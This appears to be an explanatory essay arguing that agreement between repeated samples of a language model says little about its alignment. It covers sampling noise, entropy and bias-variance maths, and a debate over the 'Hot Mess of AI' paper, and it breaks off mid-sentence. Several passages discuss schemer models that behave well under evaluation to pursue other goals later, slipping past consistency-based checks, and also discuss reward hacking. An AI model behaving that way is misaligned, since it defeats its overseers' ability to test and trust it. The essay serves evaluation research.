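# Why behavioral consistency across samples is a poor proxy for alignment

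## What does consistency across samples mean, and how is it scored?

Consistency across samples is how much a language model's answers agree when it gets the same prompt several times. Researchers score it to find out how predictable a model is, or how confident it is in an answer. The score compares answers only with each other, so anyone can compute it without knowing which answer is right. This convenience has made it a popular proxy for properties that are harder to measure, including alignment, which roughly means that a model behaves as the people who build and use it have good reason to want.

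A group of business researchers, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from published marketing and management articles and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They put every hypothesis to the model ten times in identical words. In the 2025 round, with GPT-5 mini, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. Only the remaining 13% or so drew mixed verdicts. Someone who looked at agreement alone would see 86.8% of the hypotheses with a perfect record and could not tell that 16% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The errors also leaned one way. On hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support, the model was right just 16.4% of the time, because it tended to call whatever it read true. (Published findings make an imperfect answer key, as the researchers concede, and GPT-5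 mini is well behind current models. The pattern matters more than the percentages.)

To judge how much consistent answers show about whether a model behaves well, we need to know where the variation between answers comes from and how the common scores treat it.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. One complete answer drawn in this way is a sample. The temperature setting T controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw score z for each token by T before turning the scores into probabilities:

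pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1. The probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model always takes its most probable token. An evaluator can therefore raise a model's measured consistency by lowering the temperature, without changing the model.

Even zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because a busy server processes requests in batches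 of varying size, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding errors occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Training shapes the probabilities that a model samples from. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. After pretraining alone, it continues a prompt the way such text usually continues, so it may follow a question with another question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on prompts paired with good responses, making each token of those responses more probable. The model learns to imitate these demonstrations, so the kind of answer it gives depends on what their writers or selectors considered good.

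In preference training, the model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a human rater or another model picks the best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those choices and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods make the kinds of answer that raters preferred more likely, which can make repeated samples more alike whether or not the raters had good reasons for their choices.

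Here, alignment means the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users have good reason to want, judged against a standard outside the model. For the business hypotheses, that standard was the published result. For a dangerous request, it might be a written policy on refusals, and for a moral dilemma, the considered judgment of informed people. Some of these standards are contested, and some questions have no readily available standard. A consistency score only compares the model's answers with one another, so it can miss a steady departure from the standard.

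### Same prompt, reworded prompt, opposite prompt

"Consistency" has no settled meaning in this literature. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. One useful way to distinguish them is by what the evaluator changes between answers.

The evaluator may sample again from the same prompt. This tests consistency across samples in the strict sense, because the outputs can differ only through random sampling and any variation the server introduces. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency by making the model produce tokens it normally wouldn't.

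The evaluator may also reword the prompt while keeping its meaning, and check that the answer stays the same. A recent variant keeps the question unchanged but puts an irrelevant sentence before it, which should not change the answers. For instance, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, placed a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

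When a question is reframed as its opposite, the answer should change, so a consistency score should not reward identical outputs. If a model calls a statement true, it should call the statement's negation false, a property researchers call negational consistency. A model that answered "true" to everything would look perfectly consistent across repeated samples and paraphrases but fail on negated statements. Negating each business hypothesis and asking again would be a simple way to expose the habit that Cicek and colleagues found.

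### The scores

Take ten answers to one borderline request. Seven refuse, two comply in part and one complies in full.

The simplest score is the majority share, the fraction of answers in the largest group. Here it is 7/10, or 0.7. This score doesn't reflect how the minority answers vary, so it would be 0.7 whether the other three all complied in full or each did something different.

Shannon entropy takes the whole spread into account. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

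H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The result, measured in bits, is zero when every answer falls into one group and highest when the groups are the same size. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, which add up to about 1.16 bits. The maximum for three groups is 1.58 bits.

Both scores presuppose that someone has sorted the answers into groups. For free text that is most of the work, since a model can word one answer in a thousand ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed the method that has since become standard, semantic entropy. It has three steps:

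1. Draw a number of answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, given the question. ("Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence.) A second, smaller language model does the checking.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers within each group and take the entropy over the groups.

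In their worked example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over exact wordings is 0.94 with natural logarithms (1.36 bits). Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33 (0.47 bits), because most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. For those models, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a discrete version of semantic entropy, which groups samples by entailment and applies the Shannon formula above to the share of samples in each group. The paper used ten samples per question at temperature 1.

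The sorting can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, though for most purposes the answers agree. The method would also separate two refusals that cite different reasons, because they do not entail each other.

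A softer approach drops the groups and measures how far apart the answers are. For M answers a₁ to aM and some distance d between two texts, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 2/(M(M−1)) × Σ d(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Most of the metrics in the review by Novikova and colleagues are averages of this sort, with similarity in place of distance. Early ones counted shared words. Later ones compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, by taking the cosine of the angle between them. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) recommends average cosine similarity over entailment, arguing that entailment is all or nothing and penalizes an answer for adding a correct detail. But someone has to choose how to measure distance, and the choice affects the score. In the refusal example, the ten answers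 make 45 pairs, and the decisions differ in 23 of them. If every difference counts as distance 1, D is 0.51. If partial compliance counts as halfway between refusing and complying, D drops to 0.33.

For tasks with only two outcomes there is a neater formula. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run an agent K times on one task and let p be the fraction of runs that succeed. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is p(1−p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

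1 − p(1−p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

They average this over all tasks and call it outcome consistency. In one of their examples, an airline agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. With p = 0.6, the score is 0.04, close to the minimum. An agent that approved all five requests or denied all five would score 1.

The three-way refusal example doesn't fit this formula until someone decides where partial compliance belongs, and that decision moves every score:

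| How the evaluator groups the ten answers | Majority share | Entropy (bits) | Share of pairs that differ | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 7, partly comply 2, comply 1 | 0.7 | 1.16 | 0.51 | does not apply |
| Partial compliance counts as refusing: 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Partial compliance counts as complying: 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The model did the same thing in all three rows. A report that gives a consistency score without the grouping rule leaves out much of the result.

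Small samples tend to make a model look more consistent than it is. If an agent's true success rate is p, the expected value of the outcome score over K runs is (2p−1)² + 4p(1−p)/K. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Entropy has a similar problem. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that estimates of semantic entropy based on counting how samples fall into groups tend to be too low. This is because small samples often miss rare behaviors, which then add nothing to the measured spread. Ten samples have about a 60% chance of missing a behavior that appears 5% of the time, and 5% is a high rate if the behavior is helping with something dangerous.

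### Scoring without an answer key

None of these formulas requires a correct answer, which is a large part of their appeal. Labels are expensive, go out of date, and don't exist for questions that no human can answer. A consistency score needs only a model, a prompt and some computing time.

Comparing samples can also reveal errors without any labels, because if two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct, since ten matching answers may all be wrong. The comparison is still useful when no other test is available.

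Moral questions are where the case looks most pressing. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, point to the trolley problem, where one must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. There is no agreed answer, so accuracy is not available as a yardstick. They propose semantic graph entropy instead. An evaluator paraphrases a question several times, collects one answer per paraphrase and treats each answer as a point in a network, with the distance between meanings as the length of each link. Each point gets a weight pᵢ in proportion to its total distance from all the others. The score is

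1 − D × (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where D is the mean pairwise distance from before. Identical answers have D = 0 and score 1. When the answers all lie about equally far apart, the entropy term is close to its maximum, the logarithm of the number of answers, so D does most of the work.

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), the fuller version of the project, covers 10,000 moral questions, with five paraphrases of each and answers from eleven models. A language model first generates the "rule of thumb" behind each answer, such as a one-line judgment about when lying is acceptable, and the metric compares these rules instead of the answers themselves. In the earlier version, this step raised the correlation with human ratings of consistency from 0.56 to 0.70, which is decent evidence that the metric tracks what people mean by consistency. No model scored above 0.681. Bonagiri and colleagues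 conclude that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent, which seems fair. A high score would have been harder to interpret, because a model that applied the same callous rule under every paraphrase would score very well.

Another measure for moral questions separates variation between forms of a question from variation between repeated samples of the same form. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, surveyed 28 models on 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better ("I slow down and wait for the pedestrian"), and in 680 neither was. They wrote each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orderings of the options, and drew five or ten samples per form at temperature 1.

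For a single form they compute action entropy, the Shannon entropy of the model's choices. They then average the choice probabilities over all six forms and take the entropy of that average. This is marginal action entropy. When the forms carry equal weight, the two fit together exactly:

marginal action entropy = average action entropy within a form + average divergence of each form from the overall mean

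The paper's measure of consistency between question forms uses the divergence term. If a model picks the first action ten times out of ten under one wording and the second action ten times out of ten under another, its entropy is zero within each wording but one bit across the two, the maximum for a two-way choice. Several small OpenAI models in the survey, including text-ada-001, behaved rather like this. They were confident under any given wording, so ten samples of one prompt would have made them look dependable, but their choice changed when the template or the order of the options changed.

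Entropy doesn't measure whether a model prefers the better action, but the survey can check this in its clear-cut scenarios, where one action is better. In some of them, at least seven of the 28 models put 75% or more of their probability on the worse action, such as faking a foul in basketball or dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck. Low entropy in those cases meant a firm preference for cheating. The scoring also obscures consistent refusals. Scherrer and colleagues drop invalid answers, including refusals, and if a model gives no valid answer to some form of a question, they record its choice for that form as 50/50. A model that refused every time would therefore be recorded as completely undecided, though they kept this rare by telling models not to refuse.

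Some researchers treat consistent answers as beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 subjective questions five times each and took each model's most common answer as its stance. They dropped every question on which any model changed its stance under paraphrase, which left 145. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge whose outlook ran against its stance, and let it choose which side to argue. The models tended to pick the judge's side. They may still have held their original stances, since an advocate can argue a case without believing it. But the side a model will defend evidently depends on more than repeating and rewording a question can reveal.

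Wu and colleagues make the most recent argument for label-free scoring. Their score compares 30 answers to the original prompt with 30 answers to versions that open with an irrelevant sentence, and it falls as the two sets become less similar. Plain repetition can leave a model stuck on the same wrong answer, and the added sentence is meant to prevent this. They test how well the score picks out correct answers using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On elementary arithmetic problems, their method reached 0.917, compared with 0.861 for agreement between repeated samples. On high-school statistics questions, it reached 0.597, compared with 0.577.

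The label-free score is a good guide on one of the two benchmarks, arithmetic and statistics, and a very poor one on the other. Wu and colleagues could find this out only because both benchmarks come with answer keys. Nobody can run that check on moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, which is where evaluators most want a label-free score.

### Variance as a liability

Engineers also value consistency for reasons unrelated to missing labels. Rabanser and colleagues start from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, where, they write, "variance is a liability". Flight software, for example, has to respond the same way every time. Operators can put guardrails around a known set of failure cases, but if a system fails at random one time in ten, they don't know which cases to guard. The same reasoning underlies more specialized scores such as the Safety Stability Index, which measures how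 consistently a model refuses.

Their study is probably the most careful attempt to bring this outlook to AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. It defines twelve metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up under rewording and technical faults), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same outcome from run to run, performs similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose a good deal. Smaller models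 were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that more capable models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

The five runs used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it. At that setting, differences between runs come mostly from the numerical noise that Thinking Machines traced and from anything that differs in the agent's surroundings. The moral survey drew ten samples at temperature 1, which measures the spread of the model's possible answers. Both measures are called consistency, but their values are not comparable.

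Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude value alignment from their study, and they use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks operating rules and how much harm results. They also leave the safety score out of the overall reliability score, which averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety failures are rare and severe, they argue, so an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still score well. They accept that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. They also warn against treating the reliability score as proof of good conduct, because an agent that scores well on all three measures may still be working toward something its user never wanted.

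## Why can a perfectly consistent model still be misaligned?

A few lines of algebra show that any score based on agreement between samples can be high even when an agent is reliably pursuing the wrong goal.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a chatbot rates how dangerous it is to combine two medicines, on a scale from 0 to 10, and pharmacologists agree that the right rating is 8. Call the chatbot's rating in one sample x, the right rating y, and the chatbot's average rating over many samples m. The error in one sample is then

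x − y = (x − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over all samples. The gap m − y is the same every time, and x − m averages zero because m is the mean, so the middle term disappears. Writing E for the average over samples, this leaves

E[(x − y)²] = (m − y)² + E[(x − m)²]

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the correct answer. The last term is the variance, which measures the spread of the answers around their average.

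The bias depends on the right rating y, but the variance does not. Suppose y is 8. A chatbot that answers 3 every time has zero variance and an expected squared error of 25, all of it from bias. One that answers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 equally often has a variance of 2 and an expected squared error of 2. The perfectly consistent chatbot is much worse, and someone might take the medicines on its advice.

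Dispersion metrics measure variance or a similar quantity. For numerical answers, the expected squared difference between two independent samples is exactly twice the variance. Entropy and the disagreement rate are calculated differently, but also from the model's answers alone. If the chatbot lowered every rating by 5, none of these metrics would change.

### Three models, ten samples each

Many alignment tests ask only whether the model did the right thing. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the target is always 1, and let p be the share of right answers. The expected error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Three models, each sampled ten times on one prompt, come out like this:

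| Model's record | (2p − 1)² | Entropy (bits) | Error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right 7 times, wrong 3 times | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The outcome-consistency score (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the model is right, equals 1 minus four times the variance, so it measures variance but not bias. The always-wrong model therefore ties for first with the perfect one. The model that is right seven times in ten comes last, even though it has less than a third of the always-wrong model's error.

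Oddly, nobody can compute p without already knowing which answers were right. The squaring then discards that information. Given only a score C, the most one can recover is

p = (1 ± √C)/2

A consistency score of 0.64 means that the model is right either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. At a score of 0, it is right exactly half the time, and at a score of 1, it is either always right or always wrong. The highest error rate compatible with the score therefore rises with consistency. Rabanser and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by reporting accuracy next to consistency, but it remains for anyone who sees only the consistency score.

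A model that errs at most 5% of the time must have a consistency score of at least 0.81, so a lower score proves a higher error rate. A consistent model is also easier to check, because one sample shows how it behaves on a prompt, whereas a model that errs three times in ten will pass a single check 70% of the time. But the checker must already know the right answer, because the consistency score doesn't provide it.

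Variance is also easier to remove than bias. If we take the majority answer from eleven independent samples of the model that is right 70% of the time, it will be right about 92% of the time. Majority voting doesn't help the model that is always wrong, because all of its samples are wrong.

### Swapping the labels

The same problem affects every measure of spread. For example, a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time and misaligned answers 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A model with those percentages reversed has the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the proportions, not on which kind of answer each one belongs to.

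No function of spread alone can guarantee that a model is aligned. Suppose someone proposes such a function and a threshold, and claims that every model beyond the threshold is aligned. For any mostly aligned model that passes, we can imagine a second model that gives a misaligned answer whenever the first gives an aligned one, and an aligned answer whenever the first doesn't. Both have the same spread, so both pass, even though the second is mostly misaligned.

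Scores based on distance need slightly more care, since a swap could change which answers lie close together. The ten answers to the borderline request (seven refusals, two partial compliances and one full compliance) had a mean pairwise distance of 0.33 when partial compliance counted as halfway. Swapping refusal and full compliance leaves every distance unchanged, so a model with seven full compliances, two partial compliances and one refusal also scores 0.33, even though its behavior would be much worse if the request was for help with a weapon.

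Consistency doesn't guarantee correct answers, but consistent answers may still usually be right in practice, as most of ChatGPT's unanimous verdicts on the business hypotheses were.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have studied this problem for more than a century in terms of reliability and validity. Petersen (2024), in *Validity*, summarizes reliability as repeatability, consistency and precision, and validity as accuracy, utility and meaningfulness. Validity depends on how the scores are used. A consistency score may therefore be a valid measure of how predictable a model is and still be a poor measure of alignment.

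An old case from astronomy shows the difference between consistency and accuracy. The British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, because the assistant's observations disagreed with his own. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a chapter on the statistics of mental tests, recounts that later researchers found consistent differences in how long observers take to register a star's passage. An observer can have the same delay every night, so repeating the observation won't reveal it.

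The classical theory treats an observed score x as the sum of a true score t and an error e, where the error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score. The variances then add up:

σₓ² = σₜ² + σₑ²

Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores, σₜ²/σₓ². Test theorists often measure validity as the correlation between observed scores and some outside criterion c. For a set of language models, c might be an expert panel's judgment of how well each one behaves. If the error has no correlation with c either, then x and c vary together only through t, and

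corr(x, c) = corr(t, c) × √reliability

A test's validity can never exceed the square root of its reliability. This follows from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, because no correlation can exceed 1. A test with a reliability of 0.25, for example, has a validity of at most 0.5. So if a model's behavior varies a lot between samples, one sample per prompt will be a poor guide to anything, including alignment.

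Reliability sets only an upper bound on validity because it does not constrain corr(t, c). With perfect reliability, validity can be as high as 1, but it can also be zero if the test consistently measures something unrelated to good behavior, or negative if it measures the opposite.

"True score" is also a misleading name. It means the average score over endless repetitions, whatever that average happens to be. The chapter imagines students who report their age after flipping a coin, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. After enough flips the average comes close to the real age. If every student instead took five years off, the average would settle on the wrong age, and the theory would call that wrong age the true score. (The reported ages would also correlate perfectly with the real ones, since a correlation ignores a constant shift. Even a high validity coefficient can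 hide a bias that all the models share.)

The chapter's other example is sexing chicks. Someone who misjudges a male chick can only call it female, so errors don't cancel out. The same is true of a request that a model should always refuse, since the only possible error is to comply.

Raising a test's reliability can lower its validity. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* traces this discovery to the psychometrician Gulliksen in 1945. If the questions on a ten-question exam are so alike that anyone who gets one right gets them all right, the exam is extremely reliable but can only sort people into two groups. An evaluator who kept only the prompts that models answer consistently would run a similar risk, because this would remove borderline requests first.

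### Measuring both parts in real models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether highly capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship program run by the AI company Anthropic, they split the errors of actual language models into bias and variance.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model fixed and ask it the same question repeatedly, so most of their variance comes from random sampling. On multiple-choice questions they also change the worked examples placed before the question, which adds some variation between prompts. Their main measure is

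error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

with the top and the bottom each summed over all questions before dividing. At 0, the model makes the same error every time. At 1, all of its error comes from inconsistency.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind current models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and questions about an AI's attitude to things like its own survival. Each question was sampled at least 30 times. A check with 100 samples showed that the overall estimates stabilize by about 30 samples, though estimates for single questions may not.

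For the multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for each option, and the researchers used a version of the decomposition suited to probabilities. If f is the set of probabilities in one sample, f̄ is their geometric mean over all samples (rescaled to add up to 1), and y puts all its probability on the correct option, then

average error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. As before, the correct answer y appears only in the first term.

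They apply the right-or-wrong split from the three-model table to the software bugs by scoring each unit test, an automatic check that the repaired program either passes or fails. For a single test that a model passes with probability p, error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to p. A model that fails the test once in a hundred runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99. An excellent model can score very high because error-incoherence measures the makeup of the errors, not their number.

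Hägele and colleagues write that "bias is only defined relative to a target", so they chose tasks with known answers, unit tests or labels for the desired response. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models reply freely, bias was no longer well defined, and they could report only how much the replies varied, using embeddings. Those replies concern subjects like shutdown and self-preservation, where an evaluator would most want to know the bias.

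On the multiple-choice form of a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample, giving the question one of the highest variances in the set. If the model had chosen self-preservation all 30 times, the variance would have been zero.

The firmest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and this held across the tasks. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and did the same with actions on the software bugs. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. Using the setting that companies provide to make a model reason for longer had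 a much smaller effect, mostly in the opposite direction.

They also drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged up to 32 answers at a time. As the algebra predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples combined, and the bias did not change. An agent acting in the world often can't average this way, because it can't undo an action and try again.

The results on model size are less clear-cut. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors also became more consistent with size on easy MMLU questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. A separate experiment trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they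 learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

### Accidents or wrong goals?

From these results, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that developers train into a model, and recommend more work on those, including on reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

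The paper further divides bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias may both shrink toward zero. A model that perfectly pursued a mistaken objective would be completely consistent, and all its remaining error would come from the developers' mistake in setting that objective.

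The inference about accidents drew quick criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper gave "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning, then drew conclusions that relied on the everyday one. A broken model that always gives the same output is perfectly "coherent" by this measure. RobertM also saw no reason to be reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as almost entirely "incoherent".

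One co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* conceded part of this in a reply, suggesting the name "cross-sample error-consistency" and agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The revised paper says "error-incoherence", though the conference abstract still has the old term. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologized for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He agreed that the broken model counts as coherent, but thought a model with tiny bias and larger variance would put us in a much better position, because any bad behavior would be less likely to persist across copies of the model or over time.

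That is a fair answer about persistent wrong goals, but it doesn't make high error-incoherence a sign of safety. The researchers say that random failures can also do serious harm.

Whether error-incoherence rises with model size is harder to settle. RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models grew on four of the five groups of questions, and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons show a clear rise with intelligence. But one of those is the experiment with tiny networks, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, machines and institutions by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Both are weak evidence for a claim about advanced AI. The revised blog post's more modest claim, that size has an inconsistent relationship with error-incoherence, fits the evidence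 better.

RobertM also objected that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, and that this is different from a propensity to pursue something else. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, but it matters here because developers would need to fix the two problems in different ways. A model that consistently gives a wrong answer out of ignorance has the same bias as one that consistently gives it to please the user, so the decomposition can't distinguish between them.

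*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation with length but suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and might have little to do with the models. Splitting each question's answers at the median length doesn't rule this out, because more options would still look plausible in the longer half.

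*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the researchers grouped different faults together. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction over a long task, fail to look for information it needed, or have the facts and act badly because its values are wrong. The post proposes repeating failed runs with the instruction restated just before the decision, then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. If a failure persists after both changes, that would suggest a problem with values. The post doesn't report running these tests. Wrong values would also often produce the same bad action every time, which the decomposition counts as bias. But the proposal is good, because variance alone doesn't show why a model's behavior changed.

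The underlying disagreement is about what capable systems will be like. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models don't naturally behave as optimizers, systems that steadily push toward a goal, and that making them do so takes considerable effort. RobertM replied that AI companies are making that effort. Sohl-Dickstein answered that companies work to reduce total error, without aiming at any particular mix of bias and variance.

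In a comment on the critique, David Johnston gave a reason the mix might be informative. A capable system with a wrong goal would usually know its best move and make it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures would then be evidence against a powerful system pursuing the wrong goal. He still thought the paper could fairly be called "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. Another commenter noted that the best move is sometimes to randomize, as in games where a predictable player loses, so a very capable system could vary its behavior a lot on purpose.

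RobertM's remaining complaint was that the paper assumes away schemers, models that behave well under evaluation in order to pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein said that a schemer fits the framework as a case of bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true over the schemer's whole lifetime, but an evaluator can measure only its behavior during tests. RobertM replied in the comments that schemers may look "incoherent" but friendly at that stage. A schemer that behaved well in testing, apart from occasional random slips, would have a small error, almost all of it variance, and would get the same score as an honest model that made the same slips.

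## How well does agreement between samples track being right?

When a question has a right answer, agreement between samples is some evidence that the model has found it. The best-known use of this evidence is majority voting, which samples a model several times and returns the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early success in which the language model PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of grade-school maths problems with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40. The strength of the evidence depends on the questions and on whether the model makes different mistakes across samples or repeats the same ones.

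### Why voting helps on some questions and hurts on others

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n+1)/2 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. With 15 samples, at least eight must be right. If p = 0.6, this happens about 79% of the time. If p = 0.4, it happens about 21% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single sample. With 101 samples the figures are about 98% and 2%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simple bound on how fast the vote settles: above one half, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), and below one half the same expression limits the chance of a right one.

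Repeated samples from one model meet the independence condition on any given question, because the software draws each one separately from the same distribution. But they all have the same probability p of being right. Voting helps a lot if the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, but not at all if it is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, even though single-sample accuracy is 60% in both cases.

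Real models fall somewhere between the two. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judge nine times whether a coding agent's work met each of a list of criteria. On 80.2% of the criteria the model was right more often than not, and there a vote over seven judgments was right 99.6% of the time. On the remaining 19.8%, one judgment was right 10.5% of the time and a vote over seven only 2.4%. (The split comes from the same nine judgments, which exaggerates the contrast.)

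A rise in average accuracy can hide the questions on which voting makes a model less accurate. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Many of these losses must be small, since voting can lower accuracy by at most ten points on a question that a model gets right one time in ten. The average still rose because a few questions had large gains, of up to 70 points.

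With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even when p is below one half. If 30% of samples give the right number and the other 70% scatter over many different wrong numbers, the right one still comes first. If 40% of samples land on the same wrong number, that number wins. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples match:

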